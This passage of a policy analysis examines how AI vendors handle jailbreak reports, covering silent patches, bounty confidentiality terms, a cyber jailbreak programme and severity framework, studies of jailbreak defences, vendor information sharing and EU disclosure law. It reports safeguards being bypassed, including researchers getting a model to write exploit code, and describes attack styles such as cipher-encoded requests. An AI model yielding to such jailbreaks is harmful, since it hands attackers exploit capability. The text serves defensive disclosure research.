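The dates of the comparisons also matter. Longpre and colleagues looked at Anthropic's security form in July 2025, and Anthropic has since closed the programme that used it and moved its reports to the public security bounty.

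The security bounty's terms come closest to coordinated disclosure, but they still allow a silent patch. Anthropic supports the finder's right to publish and promises credit, with permission, in "any public disclosure we make", but it does not promise to make one. The policy itself sets no deadline for the written confirmation, although it also tells finders to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Anthropic may pay $100, the amount Guan received for Comment and Control, for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, so changing the documentation is a recognised way of closing a report.

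### The cyber jailbreak programme

Anthropic's most open terms for jailbreaks followed a dispute with the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in late June that the jailbreak's severity was still contested.

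Anthropic publicly announced its fix for this jailbreak. It credited Amazon's researchers with the report, without naming them, and described a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also admitted that the classifier would wrongly flag harmless coding requests more often. Vendors disclosed much less in the CERT/CC jailbreak cases. However, the government had already forced Anthropic's model offline, so the company could hardly have restored it without an explanation.

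Anthropic also launched a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms are much looser than those for biological and chemical jailbreaks because of outside pressure more than the size of the risk. The timing supports this explanation, but Anthropic may also consider weapons information more dangerous to release, or have adopted the norms that security researchers already expect.

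Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade jailbreaks by their own, often unpublished, criteria. Anthropic has published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could make the grades easier to check. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
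- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which assessors can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically CJS-0.

On the fourth question, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But Microsoft used its own severity rating to decide whether the Copilot audit-log flaw deserved a CVE. If a vendor used this framework the same way, keeping a jailbreak confidential would make it less likely to qualify for public notice.

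The draft has no rule on when a vendor should tell users or publish a record. Anthropic's firmest promise to notify anyone is to the US government. It has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.

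## Arguments for and against quiet fixes, and the proposed remedies

Vendors explain particular decisions to stay silent but seldom defend the practice in general. The main arguments for it are that users of a hosted service don't need to take any action, that nobody can fully fix a jailbreak, and that publishing flaws helps attackers.

### Users have nothing to install

Microsoft used this argument when it declined to tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's audit log. It has some force, because busy security teams have limited attention for notices and gain little from one that requires no action. The disclosure-policy bulletin *Policy Pulse* (disclose.io, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, set aside a backlog of about 29,000 CVEs in April to concentrate on the most important ones.

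The argument fails when a flaw has effects that outlast the fix, such as gaps in a log or a stolen key. It also fails for installed tools whose users have pinned an old version.

A fix can also affect users. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested five ways of blocking newly found jailbreaks. All five made the models refuse more harmless requests, though by a margin they considered acceptable. A business that builds on a model would want to know why its customers' ordinary requests had started to fail.

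The argument mostly holds for a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce forbidden text. But it concerns only users, so it doesn't justify withholding credit, keeping the flaw out of public records or leaving other vendors uninformed.

### Nobody can fully fix a jailbreak

Flaws are normally published only after they are fixed, but a vendor may never be able to say that it has fixed a jailbreak. Google has said that fixing such issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote and dispute.

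Google's description is sometimes right. CyberScoop reports that work with US and British government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch the flaw.

Other fixes need much less. Peng and colleagues gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence, a filter trained on these imitations and harmless prompts, cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. The cut was 93.6% for variants it had not seen, such as requests in Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher. A defence that searched for patterns of text also did well against the original strategies, but lost much more of its effect against the variants. So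 a vendor that has one example can often block a class of jailbreaks, but a cruder fix may stop little beyond the reported wording.

These results come from GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old, and the filter only faced variants that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas a determined attacker would keep adapting. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that learns from the attacks it misses. Starting with no stored examples, it raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after only about 90 hostile prompts. A fifth of the attacks still got through, and the researchers had deliberately chosen models with weak protection of their own.

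The vendors are therefore probably right that a complete fix is out of reach, but this does not mean that no date is safe for publication. A vendor can publish once the reported technique and its close variants stop working, or at a fixed deadline, and it can leave out the prompt. A notice describing the general technique, the affected models and the dates would be enough to credit the finder and create a record. If the fix is partial, the vendor can say so in the notice.

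### Publication helps attackers

AI has made this argument stronger, because even a vague notice may be dangerous while a flaw remains unpatched. In September, the security expert Schneier (2026) quoted an open-source maintainer in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. The maintainer's AI agents had found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about, and he could have used it well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this speed seems incompatible with open-source projects' current embargoes.

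This is a good reason to stay silent until a fix is ready, but a poor one afterwards. The same agents also make it more likely that someone else will find the flaw independently, so secrecy protects users for less time.

Anthropic has accepted this reasoning for flaws it finds in other vendors' software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) cuts the time before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old norm assumed that fixes were made at human speed and that two finders were unlikely to find the same bug. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figures.

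Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. Public notice of a flaw and its technical details can therefore be released on separate dates, which would also suit jailbreaks.

Short deadlines may be hard to keep. Anthropic still holds unpublished reports of serious flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit, and it has given the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The policy also allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

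The new deadlines apply to Anthropic when it finds flaws in other vendors' products, but do not commit it to publishing flaws in Claude on the same schedule. Its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids disclosure without consent even after a fix. Some difference is defensible because a jailbreak that one vendor has blocked may still work on another vendor's model, whereas details of a patched software bug are useless against updated machines. That risk is a reason to warn other vendors before publishing, but the bounty's confidentiality terms may prevent such warnings.

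Anthropic's observation about rediscovery concerns software bugs and may not apply to jailbreaks, but the available evidence suggests that jailbreaks are not very hard to find. According to *Policy Pulse*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If jailbreaks are this plentiful, keeping one secret offers little protection, and so does fixing one, unless the fix covers the whole class.

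Publication also helps defenders. Chang and colleagues built a system that collects public jailbreak prompts and summarises attack strategies from research papers. It would have much less material to draw on if finders published nothing.

### Liability and competition

Critics suggest that a vendor might prefer not to acknowledge a report because doing so could expose it to legal liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". As evidence that liability worries the industry, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favor of a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later retreated from that position.

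The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored or concealed any report for that reason. The theory also explains an unanswered report better than it explains a silent fix, because a vendor that fixes a jailbreak has probably created internal records of the work, and those could help a plaintiff too.

The evidence on competition is just as indirect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that competitive incentives may keep a developer from passing on a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum should know what worries AI companies because they are its members, but those members also have an interest in light reporting rules. Neither source connects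 these pressures to a particular silent patch, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company kept quiet because it feared a lawsuit or because its safety team was too busy to write an advisory.

### What it costs not to warn other vendors

In a hypothetical example of what could be at stake, a jailbreak works on four vendors' models, and the finder reports it to one of them. Each day that one vendor's model remains open to the jailbreak counts as one vendor-day of exposure.

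Suppose the first vendor fixes the jailbreak on day 5 and tells nobody. The other three discover it themselves on day 90 and fix it at once. Total exposure is 5 + 3 × 90 = 275 vendor-days. If all four had heard about it on day 0 and the other three had taken until day 20 to fix it, the total would have been 5 + 3 × 20 = 65 vendor-days.

Most of the gap between silence and sharing comes from assuming that the other vendors need 90 days to find the jailbreak. If they found and fixed it on day 30, silence would lead to 95 vendor-days of exposure, only 30 more than sharing. The gap also shrinks if the jailbreak works on fewer models, or if the warned vendors are slow to act. The calculation also gives every vendor-day equal weight, although exposure does no harm unless someone uses the jailbreak.

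That last simplification matters because telling more companies creates more chances of a leak. Suppose the jailbreak leaks on day 5, just after the first vendor's fix. Attackers can then use it against the other three until day 20, which accounts for 45 of the 65 vendor-days. Sharing would do more harm than silence if the leak made attacks more than about 5.7 times as frequent on those days. If the chance of a leak were one in ten, that threshold would rise to about 48 times. An increase of that size is conceivable when a jailbreak known to a few people reaches social media. The case for sharing therefore depends on whether recipients can fix the flaw quickly and keep it private.

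The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products, raised the same worry. It requires manufacturers to tell the authorities within 24 hours about vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, possibly before a patch exists. ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"* describes an open letter in which senior figures from more than 50 organisations called the plan counterproductive. The 24-hour deadline remained, but supplementary EU rules let the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. According to an EU explanation of those rules, one accepted ground for delay is that a team due to receive the report cannot keep the information confidential.

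### Getting a report to every vendor

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built alongside their survey, addresses the failure to warn other vendors. A finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit. The answers determine the later questions, and only six fields are required. The tool then generates a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the system the finder named. It sends the report to all the recipients the finder selects from dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases.

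With this tool, the first vendor no longer decides whether the others hear about a flaw. By default the tool stores no reports, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. It cannot make a recipient reply, credit the finder or publish anything. But some of the databases on its list publish reports, so a finder can use it to create a public record without the vendor's help. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it speeds up fixes.

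AI companies can share information about flaws privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among its examples. The six participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The Forum designed these arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

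The agreement is in use. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", among other things, and that this had supported safety improvements. So companies do share some information, despite the lack of visible sharing that Longpre and colleagues found. But the Forum does not say how many jailbreaks members have shared, how soon after a report they share them or how long fixes take, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement would have cut the invented 275 vendor-days to 65.

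The six members also do not include DeepSeek, Mistral or X, all of which CERT/CC contacted about the shared jailbreaks of April 2025. The Forum plans to extend sharing to other frontier companies, but the agreement would still address only one of the four omissions, because it does not provide credit for finders, notice to users or a public record.

### Publishing after an embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to narrow their confidentiality terms now. Agreements could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders would be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected vendors about the flaw. Vendors would not have to publish anything themselves. A vendor could make these changes alone, and Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme already runs without a confidentiality agreement.

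Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and grade each report by a common standard. It would then notify all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a bounty from a fund the vendors pay into. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the vendor took to fix them.

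This is the only proposal here that addresses all four omissions, though users would learn of a flaw mainly through the finder's account. Fix-time statistics would supply some of the missing evidence about silent patching because they would count jailbreaks whose finders never go public. CERT/CC already does much of this work for software and has done it for a few jailbreaks. A clearinghouse would add common grading, payment and secure handling of weapons-related material. But it would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks and depend on vendors' money and cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say how long the embargo should last.

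The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AISI have been more cautious. In September 2025 they published work, including AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, that sets out principles for programmes inviting outsiders to report ways past AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. An identifier would help a finder show later that a vendor had received the jailbreak. The two bodies also warn that sorting reports takes considerable effort and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

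They left open several questions on which the other proposals depend, including how to handle attacks that work on several models, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, and how public a programme should be. Severity is hard for any clearinghouse to judge because the same jailbreak may be trivial in a chatbot and serious in an agent with access to a company's files.

### Legal duties to give notice

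The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes close to outlawing silent patches for the products it covers. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publicly describe the vulnerability, identify the affected product, state the impact and severity, and help users fix the problem. In justified cases it may delay publication, but only until users have had the chance to apply the patch. Most of the arguments above support a temporary embargo of this kind.

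The Act entered into force in 2024, but its publication rule applies only from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. A flaw that a researcher reports privately and nobody exploits does not trigger this reporting duty. The publication rule contains nothing about crediting the finder, and it does not require vendors to warn competitors whose separate models share a jailbreak.

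The Act's reach over hosted models is limited. Under guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses is not "on that basis alone" a covered product. The guidance is not legally binding, though national authorities will probably follow it. The Act therefore seems not to cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it is much more likely to cover a coding agent that a company sells for installation on customers' machines.

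Phone apps complicate this division. The Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and that a product needs in order to work, and it gives the example of a mobile app that relies on the manufacturer's online service. A chatbot app can do little without its model, so the model may count as part of the product. Even then, it is unclear whether a jailbreak that produces forbidden text is a vulnerability under a cybersecurity law, or whether a new filter on the vendor's servers is a "security update". A prompt injection that steals a customer's keys would more easily count as a vulnerability under the Act.
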